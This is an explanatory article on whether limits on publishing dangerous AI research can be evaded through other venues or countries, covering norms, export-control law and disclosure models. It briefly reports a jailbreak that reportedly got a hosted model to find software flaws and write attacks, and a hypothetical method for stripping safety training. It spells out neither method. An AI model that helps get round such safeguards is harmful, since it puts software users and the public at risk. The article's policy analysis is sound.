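# Whether restrictions on publishing dangerous AI research can be evaded through other venues or jurisdictions

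## What publication restrictions are and how restricted work still appears

A publication restriction is any rule, order, contract or agreed practice meant to stop or delay the release of a research result, or to limit how much detail is released. Formal restrictions rest on a law, court, licence or contract, while informal ones rely on persuasion, professional norms or voluntary agreements. Governments and scientists have tried both in nuclear physics, cryptography, computer security and the study of dangerous pathogens. The practice is newer in artificial intelligence. Most AI researchers publish freely and expect others to do the same, and serious debate over exceptions began in 2019.

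Restricted work often appears anyway. Researchers may take it to another venue, such as a journal, conference, preprint server (a site where researchers post papers before peer review), code host, book or website. They may also take it to another jurisdiction, the territory and people that a state's law can reach. AI researchers have many such options. In *Managing the Risks of AI Research* (2021), the Partnership on AI, a coalition of companies, universities and civil-society groups, counts blog posts and open-source code as publication because some AI work bypasses peer review.

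### What people want to hold back

Research that raises the general capability of AI systems is the broadest target for restriction. In *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research*, Scher (2026) asks how governments could check compliance with a proposed treaty that would halt work towards superintelligence, AI far beyond human ability. The draft treaty would ban some research and require monitoring of other research. Much of this work needs little computing power. Scher cites an estimate that about half of the algorithmic innovations behind two large language models, Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3, took less computing capacity than eight Nvidia H100 chips provide. He knows of no method that could reliably find every cluster of that size. Testing whether an idea still works at large scale takes far more computing power, so the later stages of research are easier to detect.

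Attack techniques are a narrower class. *AI Agents Enable Adaptive Computer Worms* (2026) presents evidence that AI agents could drive self-spreading malware that adapts as it goes. The researchers disclosed their results to the Government of Canada and planned to control access, but promised to open-source their test environment so that others could evaluate defences.

Developers sometimes withhold a whole model. In 2026 Anthropic kept Claude Mythos Preview from public use because of its skill at finding and exploiting software flaws. According to Common Dreams' opinion piece *AI Hacking Is Not the Scariest Part About Anthropic's Claude Mythos*, the model found a flaw that human experts had missed for 27 years in OpenBSD, a security-focused operating system. Someone may also want to withhold the details of such a flaw, at least until the software's maker has repaired it. An AI-found weakness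 in a widely used cipher would be harder to handle, since replacing a cipher across many devices takes longer than patching one program.

Biological design tools are models that propose proteins or genetic sequences with chosen properties. They cause concern because the same capability might help design a vaccine or a pathogen. Shevlane and Dafoe (2020), in *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge*, point out that some viruses resist vaccination, which weakens the usual claim that publishing helps defenders. Safety research can also be sensitive. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) treats tests for dangerous biological, chemical, nuclear and cyber knowledge as partly a matter of mutual interest, but warns that methods for eliciting more dangerous capabilities from a system could be sensitive to share.

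None of these classes has a clear boundary. *Reducing malicious use of synthetic media research* (Ovadya and Whittlestone, 2019) describes a "composition problem", in which two harmless-looking results combine into a harmful one, and a "slow drip problem", in which a field advances so gradually that no single paper crosses a threshold. Both problems make it hard to specify what a restriction covers.

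### Paper, code, data and weights

An AI result usually consists of a paper that explains the idea, code that implements it, the data used to train the model, and the weights, which are the numbers the model has learned. A developer can release any of these and keep the others. Weights that anyone may download are called open weights. A developer can also keep the weights private and let people use the model through a website or programming interface, which makes it possible to monitor users and cut them off.

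The parts of a research release help different people. Someone with almost no technical skill can use a finished tool, while code or a trained model requires moderate skill. A bare idea may be useful only to experts, though Ovadya and Whittlestone note that it can also alert malicious people to an option they had not considered. Shevlane and Dafoe say that a publication most benefits people in a "Goldilocks zone", who can apply the knowledge but could not discover it themselves. Publishing a paper without the model's weights therefore mainly hinders people who cannot train a model, and does little to hinder a rival laboratory.

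A paper that omits material such as code or data has not necessarily been restricted. *Recognition Without Mitigation* (2025) examined 54 papers on AI agents that attack computer systems and found that 27 withheld their source code or prompts. Only 12 of those 27 acknowledged that the work could be used for both good and harm, so caution probably does not explain all the withholding. Whittlestone and Ovadya (2019), in *The tension between openness and prudence in responsible AI research*, observe that researchers often leave out models, data and code for practical or commercial reasons.

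Restrictions can apply to the timing and audience of a release as well as its content. In a staged release, the developer publishes weaker versions of a system first and watches for misuse before releasing stronger ones. Under managed access, only vetted people get the sensitive part, while the rest is public. The Partnership on AI also describes delaying release until an outside event, such as another group coming close to publishing similar work, with the expectation from the start that secrecy will be temporary.

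Anthropic has said that a model is not automatically safe just because a company keeps it internal, according to Business Today's *'Stop training new models'*, which summarises reporting by Axios.

### Who can restrict, and with what penalty

The people and bodies that can impose a restriction hold very different powers over someone who ignores it.

| Who restricts | Means | What a person who ignores it risks |
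|---|---|---|
| State | Statute, licence, secrecy order, court order | Fines, prison, loss of security clearance |
| Funder | Conditions on a grant | Loss of the grant and of future awards |
| Employer | Contract, review before publication | Dismissal, a lawsuit |
| Journal | Rejection, a demand for cuts | No publication there, or a retraction |
| Conference | Rejection, ethics review | No place in the programme |
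| Hosting platform | Terms of use | Removal of the file, a closed account |
| Peers | Criticism, an agreed pause | Loss of reputation and collaborators |

A state can punish people who never signed an agreement if they are within its jurisdiction. Scher thinks prison sentences are a plausible penalty under a research treaty and guesses that effort on frontier AI research would fall to 1–10 percent of its earlier level. Scher calls the figure speculative, and it depends on credible enforcement.

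Journals and conferences cannot stop an author from posting a paper elsewhere. They still have some influence over authors because, as the Partnership on AI stresses, formal publication helps researchers get jobs, tenure and grants. The Partnership recommends that journals and conferences send risky papers to a separate panel, which could ask for redactions, a staged release or restricting the code to vetted people. It also warns against judging a paper by the dangers its author discloses, since authors would then learn to hide them.

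Funders can also influence what researchers publish. Crootof (2019), in *Artificial Intelligence Research Needs Responsible Publication Norms*, suggests that governments and charities make a thorough risk assessment a condition of their grants. But funders and conferences can also require disclosure, so researchers who withhold material on one institution's advice may break another's rules. The Partnership on AI foresees such conflicts when a grant obliges a team to publish everything, or when a conference rejects a paper because the team withheld its training data.

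### Displacement, rediscovery and leak

Restricted work reaches the public by three routes. In displacement, its authors release it in another venue or country. In rediscovery, other people reach the same result independently and release it. In a leak, restricted material gets out without its holders' consent, through theft, carelessness or an insider.

An author displaces a paper by, for example, posting it on a preprint server after a journal refuses it. Some may do this because they could lose credit for a discovery by staying silent. The Partnership on AI has suggested that such authors instead publish a cryptographic hash, a short fingerprint of the paper that can later prove its date without revealing its contents. Other authors would object to the restriction itself. Scher expects that some people who break a research ban would post their findings openly for ideological reasons, and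 suggests that inspectors read the public literature to find them. A covert state project that broke the ban would have strong reasons not to publish.

Restricted work reappears through rediscovery only if someone else both makes the discovery and decides to publish it. Crootof describes a programmer who rebuilt an unreleased version of OpenAI's language model GPT-2 but withheld it to support the norm of restraint. Partial publication makes the discovery easier. In one scenario from the Partnership on AI, an organisation misjudges which parts of its work are safe to publish, and a student reconstructs the whole from the published parts.

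Public release is only one way people can gain knowledge or capabilities they might misuse. Shevlane and Dafoe use "counterfactual possession" to describe a would-be attacker getting the knowledge without the publication in question, by discovering it, learning it from other attackers or reading another group's paper. Commey (2026), in *Who Does Withholding Delay?*, gives a longer list for AI models: independent development, theft, leakage, access bought through intermediaries, releases by foreign or competing developers, and distillation (training a new model on the outputs of an existing one). Distillation doesn't fit neatly into any of Shevlane and Dafoe's three routes, because the copier takes no file, as a thief would, but doesn't work independently either. A person who buys access through an intermediary also gains the capability, even though nobody has released anything.

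Displacement is the only route by which the restricted person evades the restriction. A threat of dismissal or prosecution may deter that person, but not a stranger abroad who has never heard of the order. The holder needs better security to prevent leaks, and preventing rediscovery requires an agreement that includes the other groups able to do the work. Even if every author complies, the result might still be on a public website within a month, so compliance is weak evidence that a restriction has worked. A malicious reader can use the result no matter who put it there. One disclosure can also weaken the legal basis for later restrictions, because export-control laws commonly exempt research that is already public.

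### Lag, reach and usable detail

Restrictions work to varying degrees, which can mostly be measured by lag, reach and usable detail. Lag is the time between when a result is withheld and when an equivalent becomes public. Reach is the number of people who see the work. Usable detail is how much of the information that becomes available a reader could apply.

Suppose a university group finds a cheap way to strip the safety training from AI models and agrees with its funder to keep it secret for two years. Five months later, a team in another country independently posts a paper with the same idea. The restriction has failed as a delay, since it kept the idea from the public for only five of the planned twenty-four months. But the foreign paper includes no code and omits the settings that took the first group most of a year to find. A few hundred people read it, and perhaps ten of them could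 make the method work. The restriction has so far succeeded in keeping the usable details from spreading, but it will fail at that too if one of those ten uploads a finished program.

Ovadya and Whittlestone report that by 2019, Face2Face, a technique for changing a person's facial expressions on video in real time, had been public for three years, but no one had turned it into an easy-to-use product. They call the movement from theory to easy use an "access ratchet" because wider access is hard to undo. Shevlane and Dafoe note that a paper published without tools often prompts further work that makes the method easier to apply, so a measurement of usable detail goes out of date.

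The lag also differs between actors. Commey measures it separately for each kind of actor, as the time until that actor can use an adequate substitute for a specified task. A model that matches a withheld one at finding software flaws may be much worse at carrying out an intrusion, and a single date for when the rest of the world "caught up" hides such differences.

### Is a leaky restriction worth having?

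The debate over AI publication norms took shape after OpenAI decided in February 2019 not to release the full GPT-2 at once. Whittlestone and Ovadya illustrate the disagreement with the Montréal Declaration for Responsible AI (2018), which calls for limits on dissemination when misuse is likely to endanger public health or safety but also says that AI research should remain open to all. They suggest that people who disagree about restriction often differ on how large the risks are, what more powerful systems will soon require, and whether restriction works.

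Some people think restriction is futile. If enough people want a technology, another group will build and release it, and the first group's silence only deprives the world of the benefits of openness. Shevlane and Dafoe report that some of the people who rebuilt GPT-2 did so to show that a malicious actor could do it as easily. Others accept that restricted work gets out but think delay is still valuable. The Partnership on AI argues that partial or delayed release reduces the number of people with the means and motive to misuse a work, and gives more time to prepare.

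The value of a delay depends on what defenders can do with the time. In computer security they can often write a patch within weeks, and the software's maker is the obvious party to warn. Realistic fake video exploits a weakness in human eyesight, so there is no equivalent maker to warn. Shevlane and Dafoe conclude that AI researchers had borrowed arguments for disclosure from a field where defence is unusually easy. The difficulty of defence also weakens the case for some delays, because waiting a few months may only postpone the harm if no defence is in prospect.

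Commey also warns that withholding a model may delay the wrong people. A state agency or an organised criminal group might steal the weights or buy access through a middleman, while a volunteer who maintains public software waits for the official release. Commey does not conclude that release is better, since restriction may still keep out the many casual misusers who have no other source. The argument that restriction is futile looks weakest for these casual misusers, because a rival laboratory's ability to rebuild a model is little evidence that they could.

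Shevlane and Dafoe also reject the argument that researchers may as well publish because someone else will. They would have researchers ask what decision they would want the whole field to adopt. This is persuasive where a field can coordinate, because without a shared rule each group can use another's publication to justify its own. Where a field cannot coordinate, it faces what Ovadya and Whittlestone call the "defector problem", in which groups outside the agreement carry on and gain a competitive edge. Automated research may make matters worse. *Agentic Economies for Autonomous Scientific Discovery* (2026) warns that AI systems able to generate new knowledge rapidly could make the spread of dangerous information irreversible. If such systems also make rediscovery faster, restrictions will delay that spread for less time.

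In practice, researchers often act on both views at once. *From Public Posts to AI-Search Citations* (2026), a study of how outsiders can manipulate the sources that AI search engines cite, defends publishing its measurements because a commercial market for such manipulation already exists. It still withholds the templates and tools that would make misuse easier. This division seems sensible, since the futility argument is much stronger for facts already known in the market than for working tools.

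It is also unsettled who should decide what to withhold. Crootof warns that an organisation may exaggerate a danger to justify secrecy that serves its own interests, and proposes that it at least disclose what its system can do and why it is withholding the rest. *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (2026) goes further and would require a committee for each decision, with an independent safety reviewer, an outside expert and a signed public log, so that appeals to danger do not become a cover for "selective opacity". The Partnership on AI looked to biology for a model for a permanent body, the US National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity, which advises on whether to publish risky experiments. It noted that because the board is American and AI research is global, other countries would need boards of their own.

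## What the law forbids and where its reach ends

States can impose harsher penalties than journals or funders, but most democracies let officials stop a publication only in narrow cases. These cases are especially narrow in the United States, where the First Amendment protects speech and the press. Since *Near v. Minnesota* (1931), the Supreme Court has presumed that prior restraints, official orders that forbid publication in advance, are unconstitutional. The Court in *Near* mentioned the sailing dates of troopships in wartime as a possible exception. In *New York Times v. United States* (1971), it refused to stop newspapers from printing the Pentagon Papers, a leaked classified history of the Vietnam War. Justice Potter Stewart wrote that he would allow such an order only if disclosure would surely cause direct, immediate and irreparable damage to the nation. An AI methods paper would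 rarely meet that standard, because any harm usually depends on what its readers later build.

### What US officials can keep secret

Under the executive order on classification, US officials can classify only information that the government owns, produces or controls, so they can't classify a private laboratory's result just because they think it is dangerous.

The Atomic Energy Act of 1954 goes further for nuclear weapons and nuclear fuel. Its category of "restricted data" covers all data on the design, manufacture or use of atomic weapons, on the production of materials such as plutonium and enriched uranium, and on the use of those materials to produce energy, except data that officials have declassified or removed from the category. The definition applies no matter who did the work, so lawyers often call such data "born secret". On this reading, a physicist who has never had a government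 job or a security clearance could produce restricted data at home. Someone who discloses the data with reason to believe that it will injure the United States or help another country risks up to ten years in prison, or up to life if they intend that result. The act also lets the government ask a court to block disclosure, as it did in *United States v. The Progressive* (1979). Congress has passed no equivalent statute for AI.

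The Invention Secrecy Act of 1951 also lets officials restrict private inventions, but only through the patent system. If a defence agency concludes that publishing a patent application would harm national security, the head of the patent office must issue a secrecy order. The order lasts up to a year, and officials can renew it. An inventor who disobeys may lose the patent and face up to two years in prison, while one who complies can seek compensation. The act also requires a licence to seek a foreign patent on an invention made in the United States, unless six months have passed since the US filing. AI researchers who publish without seeking a patent largely avoid this system because the office has no application to examine.

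The main protection for government-funded work is National Security Decision Directive 189, which President Reagan issued in 1985. It makes classification the way to control the results of federally funded fundamental research, and rules out other restrictions unless a statute provides for them. A president can replace the directive without Congress, and it does not bind private foundations or companies.

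Researchers can also give up some of their freedom to publish by contract. In *Snepp v. United States* (1980), a former CIA officer published a book without submitting it for review, as he had agreed to do. The Supreme Court let the government take his profits, even though the government did not claim that the book contained classified information. Private employers rely on confidentiality agreements and trade-secret law. A court can order an employee not to reveal a secret method, but trade-secret law allows a competitor to discover the same method independently and publish it.

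### Export controls and the exclusion for published work

Export controls are the laws most likely to matter to an AI researcher, because they cover knowledge as well as goods. Under the US Export Administration Regulations, a person exports controlled technical information by sending it abroad. Revealing controlled technology or source code to a foreign national inside the United States is also an export, called a "deemed export". The disclosure counts as an export to the person's most recent country of citizenship or permanent residence. US permanent residents are not considered foreign nationals under this rule. Wilful violations carry up to 20 years in prison.

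Two exclusions keep most academic work outside these rules. The first, in section 734.7, covers unclassified technology and software that someone has made available to the public without restricting its further spread. Release through a library, an open conference or a public website qualifies. The exclusion also lets an author send a manuscript to foreign co-authors, editors or reviewers if the author intends to make it public once a journal or conference accepts it.

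The second exclusion, in section 734.8, covers technology and software that arise from fundamental research and that the researchers intend to publish. The section defines fundamental research as work in science, engineering or mathematics whose results researchers ordinarily publish and share broadly, and for which they have accepted no restrictions for proprietary or national security reasons. A sponsor may review a draft to protect its confidential data or patent rights without ending the exclusion, but the results may lose the exclusion if the sponsor can veto publication. A secrecy clause can therefore bring otherwise excluded research under export control.

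Many export laws are circular in one respect, because publishing information removes it from the control that might otherwise have stopped its export. In the United States, posting a paper openly is enough to make it "published", so an author with no secrecy obligations doesn't need a licence first. Some published encryption software is an exception, left over from a dispute litigated in *Bernstein* and *Junger*.

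Other legal duties still apply despite the exclusion. Classified information remains classified after a leak, and the person who leaked it can still go to prison. The law may also still restrict the spread of a stolen trade secret. But once an author has lawfully published an unclassified method, export law gives officials no way to withdraw it. One author's lawful publication in a permissive country can also free authors elsewhere from export controls on the same information.

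### How other countries treat publication

The European Union's dual-use regulation, Regulation 2021/821, controls items with both civil and military uses, and it covers the electronic transfer of listed technology out of the EU. A general note to its control list exempts information in the public domain, basic scientific research and the minimum information needed for a patent application. But the regulation defines basic research as work done principally to learn about fundamental principles and not "primarily directed towards a specific practical aim". An AI paper about cutting training costs might therefore not qualify as basic research, even though the US exclusion explicitly includes engineering.

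EU law also leaves more doubt about manuscripts. Its public-domain exemption applies to information that has already been made available, so a draft on its way to a foreign journal may not qualify yet. The Dutch government used this gap when it required an export licence for a manuscript on H5N1 bird flu. The issue arises only for technology on the control list or covered by a catch-all provision, such as those for weapons of mass destruction and some military uses. The regulation also lets member states control unlisted items for reasons of public security.

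The United Kingdom protects publication more directly. Under section 8 of its Export Control Act 2002, ministers cannot use export-control orders to regulate communication in the ordinary course of scientific research, or the release of information to the general public, unless the interference is necessary and goes no further than necessary. British patent law also has secrecy directions, which resemble the American ones.

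Australia's Defence Trade Controls Act 2012 makes it an offence to publish technology from the military part of the control list without approval, with a penalty of up to ten years in prison. Because the offence is publishing the technology, an author cannot escape it by arguing that the information became public when she posted it. Authors do not generally need approval to publish technology from the dual-use part of the list, but the defence minister can prohibit a publication that would harm security, defence or international relations. Amendments in 2024 added offences for supplying controlled technology to foreign nationals inside Australia and for passing it on after export. Parliament included exceptions for fundamental research and for many dealings with Britain and the United States.

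China gives officials more discretion. Its 2020 Export Control Law covers technical data and applies when a Chinese citizen or organisation provides controlled items to a foreign person. The law has no general exclusion for published work or fundamental research, although some later control notices have one, including an October 2025 notice on rare-earth technology. The government also keeps a catalogue of technologies that companies may not export or may export only with permission, and in 2020 it added some recommendation algorithms and other AI techniques. China's constitution promises freedom of speech, but Chinese courts do not strike down laws for violating it.

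China's 2021 rules on software vulnerabilities explicitly restrict publication. A product's maker must report a flaw to the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology within two days of learning of it. Researchers generally may not publish the flaw before the maker has provided a fix, and they may not release tools designed to exploit it. They also may not give undisclosed details to foreign organisations or individuals other than the maker. These rules could apply to an AI paper that reported new flaws in commercial software, even if the research was meant to be defensive.

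### The 2025 rule on model weights

US officials first wrote an export control specifically for AI models in January 2025. The Bureau of Industry and Security, which runs export controls within the Commerce Department, issued the *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), which lawyers usually call the AI Diffusion Rule. It required a licence to send the weights of the most advanced closed models to any country, with exceptions for trusted companies and destinations. The new control category, 4E091, applied to models trained with at least 10²⁶ computational operations. According to a summary by the trade-law firm Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg, the rule also covered certain weights produced abroad on advanced chips made with American technology or equipment.

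The Bureau chose weights because they are hard to replace. It reasoned that basic model designs and supporting code are often public or open to reverse engineering, while training new weights may take much more effort. Thieves could also copy weights around the world instantly. These arguments imply that a paper helps a foreign laboratory less than the trained model does, which may explain why the Bureau did not restrict papers.

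The rule also did not restrict open-weight models. The Bureau of Industry and Security described this as consistent with its general practice, which fits the older exclusion for published technology. A company could therefore need a licence to send a closed model to one foreign customer, but not to publish the weights of an equally powerful one. This makes more sense as a rule against theft and diversion than as a way to keep a capability from a rival state, since published weights are no longer secret. The Bureau also put no new restriction on using a model through a website or programming interface.

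Companies were due to comply on 15 May 2025. Two days earlier, the Trump administration announced that it was rescinding the rule and would not enforce it. GAO's *U.S. Department of Commerce, Bureau of Industry and Security* (2026), a decision by the audit office of Congress, concluded that the rule was still legally in effect a year later because the Commerce Department had not taken the legal steps to rescind it. Many commentators, including Woodward and Rogoyski (2026) in *Sovereign by necessity*, treat the announcement as the rule's end. The law firm Pillsbury warned exporters that they might still face some risk, because the government has five years to bring an export case.

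The Bureau ended this uncertainty with a rule that took effect on 19 November 2026. According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), an alert from another law firm, it removed most of the AI Diffusion Rule, including category 4E091. The US therefore no longer has a specific control on model weights. Unpublished weights may still need a licence, for example if a company wants to send them to an embargoed country or knows they will go to a weapons programme.

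The November rule mainly restricts hardware. Suppliers now need a licence to send advanced chips to a data centre if they know it will provide computing power above a set threshold to companies headquartered in China or certain other countries. The threshold is a "total processing performance" of 12 million, equal to roughly 760 Nvidia H100 chips. The rule might slow a Chinese company that needs to rent a large cluster to reproduce a frontier model. It would do little to stop the small experiments described earlier, and it does not restrict papers. The rule is interim and open for comment until 19 January 2027, so its details may still change.

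### The June 2026 order against two hosted models

Between those two rules, the Commerce Department used its existing powers against a single company. On 12 June 2026, Anthropic received a letter covering its two most capable models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) describes an order to suspend access by every foreign national, inside or outside the United States, including Anthropic's own foreign-national employees. Formally, the department had required a licence for such access.

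The National Law Review explains that Fable 5 was the same underlying model as Mythos 5, with safeguards added for public use. The Associated Press reported that Anthropic had released Fable only that week and kept Mythos to a limited group because of its hacking ability (ABC News, *Anthropic says it has taken its latest AI models offline*, 2026). Ten days earlier, President Trump had signed an order that let developers volunteer their models for up to a month of government review before release, but the June directive was compulsory.

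The apparent trigger was a jailbreak, a way of getting around a model's safeguards. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), a law firm's analysis, cites public reports that a US company had warned officials about it. The fear was that users could get Fable to find unknown software flaws and write working attacks. Anthropic disputed this, saying that the demonstration it reviewed had found only a few minor, already known flaws, and that other public models could find them without a jailbreak. If Anthropic was right, the order withheld little that an attacker could not get elsewhere. But Anthropic had a commercial interest in reaching that conclusion, and the department's letter gave no details of its security concern.

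The Commerce Department claimed two legal bases. The first, a provision of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. The second, section 744.22(b) of the export regulations, lets the Bureau tell a company that it needs a licence when there is an unacceptable risk that an item will reach military intelligence services in countries such as China or Russia.

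Both claims went beyond earlier practice. Mayer Brown notes that the Bureau had never before treated an AI model itself, as opposed to its weights or source code, as controlled technology. The Bureau had also advised in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that letting a foreign customer use software remotely is not an export if the customer receives no technology or source code. Congress was considering a bill to give the Bureau power over remote access, which suggests that many legislators thought it lacked that power. Mayer Brown accepts that the models' reported abilities gave some factual basis for concern about foreign intelligence services, but it calls the use of that concern to require a licence for every foreign person in every country unprecedented.

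These objections have some merit, but the matter is not settled. An Anthropic customer with employees in Canada sued to overturn the directive, arguing in part that Congress had not authorised it. The November rule raises a similar question about renting chips. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) notes that the Bureau had supported the remote-access bill, which Congress still had not passed when the Bureau acted. The administration now seems to think that existing law is enough in both cases, but a court may disagree.

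Anthropic cut off every customer because it could not reliably tell foreign nationals from Americans. An internet address may show roughly where a user is, but not their citizenship, and the order covered foreign nationals living in the United States. The National Law Review adds that many companies had built the models into their own software, where a foreign employee might use them without logging in to Anthropic. If Anthropic had tried to sort users by nationality, it could have violated the order by missing even one foreign national.

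Access came back in stages. On 26 June, a second letter exempted certain trusted partners, their foreign employees and Anthropic's own foreign employees from the licence requirement for Mythos 5, but exempted no one for Fable 5. *Fable's Return and Fallout* reports that Anthropic restored Fable to its customers on 1 July, about three weeks after switching it off. Woodward and Rogoyski report that the model returned with tighter safeguards. GovCon Wire reports that Anthropic also announced work with Amazon, Google and Microsoft on a common scale for judging how serious a jailbreak is, and invited outside researchers to report new ones. It is less clear whether the department formally withdrew the original letter or just allowed the models back.

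The episode shows that the US government can cut off worldwide access to a hosted model within hours. Anthropic's customers did not have the model's weights, so they lost access as soon as the company closed its service. The government also had to order only one company, which was inside US jurisdiction. A published paper is harder to withdraw because readers keep their copies, and no company can disable them all.

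The power in section 744.22(b) covers only items subject to the export regulations, which exclude published information and fundamental research that its authors intend to publish. The Bureau therefore could not use the same letter to recall a public paper. If it changed the regulations to do so, an author could challenge the order as a prior restraint. The June directive was addressed to Anthropic and, as Anthropic and its lawyers have described it in the press, did not stop the researchers who found the jailbreak from publishing their method.

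### One paper and three authors

Suppose three researchers, funded by a private foundation, write an unclassified paper on a cheaper way to train language models. One works at a university in the United States, one in the Netherlands and one in China, and each is a citizen of the country where they work. The paper describes no software vulnerabilities and contains no weapons data. They exchange drafts for several months and plan to post the paper on a preprint server.

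The US government has little power to stop the American author. It does not own or control the work, so officials cannot classify it, and Directive 189 is irrelevant because no federal money is involved. A secrecy order is possible only if someone files a patent application. She may send drafts to her co-authors because they all intend to publish, which puts the drafts outside the export regulations. This holds even if the Chinese university is on the US Entity List, because the special licence requirements for foreign organisations on that list apply only to items subject to those regulations.

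Her position changes if she does more than write the paper. WilmerHale's *US Export Controls On "AI Diffusion" Officially Paused* (2025) describes guidance that Americans may need a licence to support training AI models for Chinese organisations if they know the models will serve military intelligence or weapons of mass destruction. Helping her co-author's university run such a project could therefore be illegal even though publishing the method is not. Her employer or the foundation could also have a contractual right to delay the paper. If she had accepted such a restriction, the drafts might lose their exclusion from export controls. Most AI methods are not on the control list, however, and she would still need no licence to share them with an ordinary Chinese university.

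The Dutch author also has strong protection, because under the Dutch constitution nobody needs prior permission to publish through the press, though authors remain answerable under the law. Sending drafts to the United States or China counts as an export, but she needs a licence only if the method is on the EU list or a catch-all or national control applies. If any of these controls applied, she could not safely rely on the basic-research exemption, because the paper has a practical aim. Dutch officials could then hold up the drafts, at least until the information had lawfully entered the public domain.

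The Chinese author is the easiest to stop. Officials could decide that the method belongs in the catalogue of restricted technologies or is a state secret, and his university could refuse permission to publish. Because Chinese export law covers giving controlled technology to foreigners, he might break it by sending a draft to his foreign co-authors, long before publication.

None of the three governments can by itself enforce a publication ban against the other two authors in their home countries, though it could ask their governments for help or threaten to arrest them if they visit. So if China forbids publication after the drafts have gone out, the Dutch author can post the paper anyway. But her Chinese colleague may be punished under Chinese law for having shared it, and that risk to him could deter her.

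Once the method is posted online, US export law treats it as published information and EU law treats it as in the public domain. The American author can then repost it, teach it to foreign students and present it abroad. China can still block the website at home and penalise the Chinese author, but it cannot make foreign readers delete their copies.

After publishing a paper, the authors may still hold unpublished code, trained weights and notes on which settings worked. Each government can continue to apply its export rules to those materials, and employers can still enforce their contracts.

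## Models of restraint, rediscovery and delay

When several people hold the same dangerous result, it becomes public as soon as one of them decides to publish. In the example above, the Dutch author could post the paper even after China had forbidden her colleague to publish it. Researchers have modelled how likely such a disclosure is and how long a restriction delays people who don't yet have the result.

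### The unilateralist's curse

Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016), in *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, study situations in which any member of a group can take a step that affects everyone. In one hypothetical example, vaccine researchers accidentally create an airborne form of HIV. Most think publication is too risky, but one disagrees and mentions the discovery at a conference, and the details soon spread.

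Suppose that N groups hold a result and that each would independently publish it with probability p. One group stays silent with probability 1 − p, so all of them stay silent with probability (1 − p)^N. The chance that at least one publishes is therefore:

1 − (1 − p)^N

If p is 5 percent, the chance is about 23 percent with 5 groups, 64 percent with 20 and 92 percent with 50.

Bostrom and colleagues derive p from honest errors of judgement. Each group's estimate of the net benefit of publishing equals the true value plus a random error. Suppose the true value is −1, so publishing would do harm, and the errors are normally distributed with mean zero and standard deviation 1. Each group then has a 16 percent chance of wrongly concluding that publishing would do good. With four groups, the chance that at least one makes this mistake is about 50 percent.

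The unilateralist's curse can arise even if nobody is selfish or biased. The average estimate may be accurate, but the most optimistic group decides the outcome. The name comes from the winner's curse in auctions, where the highest bidder has often overestimated what the item is worth. The bias is reversed when any single party can block a decision, as when a treaty needs every signatory to ratify it.

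Bostrom and colleagues propose a "principle of conformity", under which people in this situation should become less willing to act alone, by enough to cancel the bias. One way to do this is for the groups to share their evidence and reasoning, although this might spread the dangerous information, and they may not know who else has the result. Another is for each group to correct its own estimate by asking what it should believe if every other group were less optimistic. In a worked example where a typical error is 1, each of two groups should publish only if it estimates the benefit at more than 0.54. With four groups, the threshold rises to 1. Bostrom and colleagues admit that few people could do this calculation for a real decision.

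A group could also keep its own opinion but defer to an existing law or custom, a majority vote, or its best guess of how such a vote would go. National law only partly solves the problem, because the country that judges publication most favourably is the most likely to allow it. If twenty governments each had an independent 5 percent chance of permitting publication, the chance that at least one did so would again be 64 percent.

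Daniel Ellsberg's leak of the Pentagon Papers probably violated the principle, since most colleagues with access to them would likely have voted against it. Bostrom and colleagues concede that such acts of defiance may have done more good than harm overall. They reply that people may remember the successes better than the failures, and that past scholars may have been so deferential that the curse partly corrected for it. An earlier version, *The Unilateralist's Curse* (Bostrom, Sandberg and Douglas, 2013), adds that the principle could help powerful groups coordinate against everyone else. A vote among the AI companies able to produce a result would leave out most of the people it might harm. But including outsiders is difficult, since they can't judge a secret properly without learning it.

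Armstrong (2016), in *Response to the Unilateralist's Curse*, accepts the mathematics of the curse but argues that existing institutions often limit the damage. A chemist who finds a promising malaria drug with possible side effects should usually pass it on, because later tests exist to catch such problems. A published paper goes through no such later tests. Armstrong thinks the curse matters most for rare disasters, badly regulated fields and new technologies, and considers future AI an example of all three.

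### When judgements are correlated

The 64 percent figure depends on the groups deciding independently. If all twenty always made the same decision, the chance of publication would be only 5 percent. If they formed four blocs of five, with each bloc following a single adviser, it would be about 19 percent. Correlation therefore makes disclosure less likely if each group's own chance of publishing stays the same.

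But correlated groups make the same mistakes. One persuasive but wrong argument could convince most of them that a method is harmless, and a majority vote would approve its release. The 2013 paper notes that majority voting can tolerate some correlation, but it can't correct an error that most voters share. One group's decision may also change the others' minds, since a rumour or partial disclosure makes silence seem less useful. Laboratories in different countries probably share fewer advisers and funders than those in the same city, so a foreign group may add more risk than another domestic one.

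Groups that lack the result must find it before they can publish it, which delays publication. Suppose that twenty groups each need five years on average to rediscover a method, with a constant chance of success over time, and that each group that succeeds has a 5 percent chance of publishing. The chance that at least one has published is about 28 percent after two years and 47 percent after five, and it eventually approaches 64 percent. If every group published as soon as it succeeded, the expected wait for the first publication would be three months. These numbers are invented, and the studies in the next section try to measure how often rediscovery happens.

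### Adding the routes together

Commey models how long withholding an AI model delays different kinds of people. The model in question is useful for both attack and defence, and its developer has four options:

- keep access under its own control;
- give selected defenders a head start and then publish the weights;
- publish the weights immediately with safeguards;
- publish them immediately with few safeguards.

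The people affected are sophisticated adversaries, such as state agencies, opportunistic misusers with few resources, and defenders spread across many organisations.

Someone who can't get the withheld model may find a substitute by any of the routes listed earlier, such as theft or a competitor's release. Commey gives each route a rate. If a route has a rate of 0.5 per year and no other route is open, the expected wait is two years. When several independent routes are open, the person needs only the first success, so the rates add and the expected wait is one divided by their sum.

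Suppose an adversary has four routes: a rival's open release (0.6 per year), independent development (0.3), theft (0.2) and access bought through a middleman (0.1). These rates are made up for illustration.

| Routes closed | Total rate per year | Expected wait |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.2 | 10 months |
| Theft | 1.0 | 12 months |
| Rival's release | 0.6 | 20 months |
| Theft and rival's release | 0.4 | 30 months |

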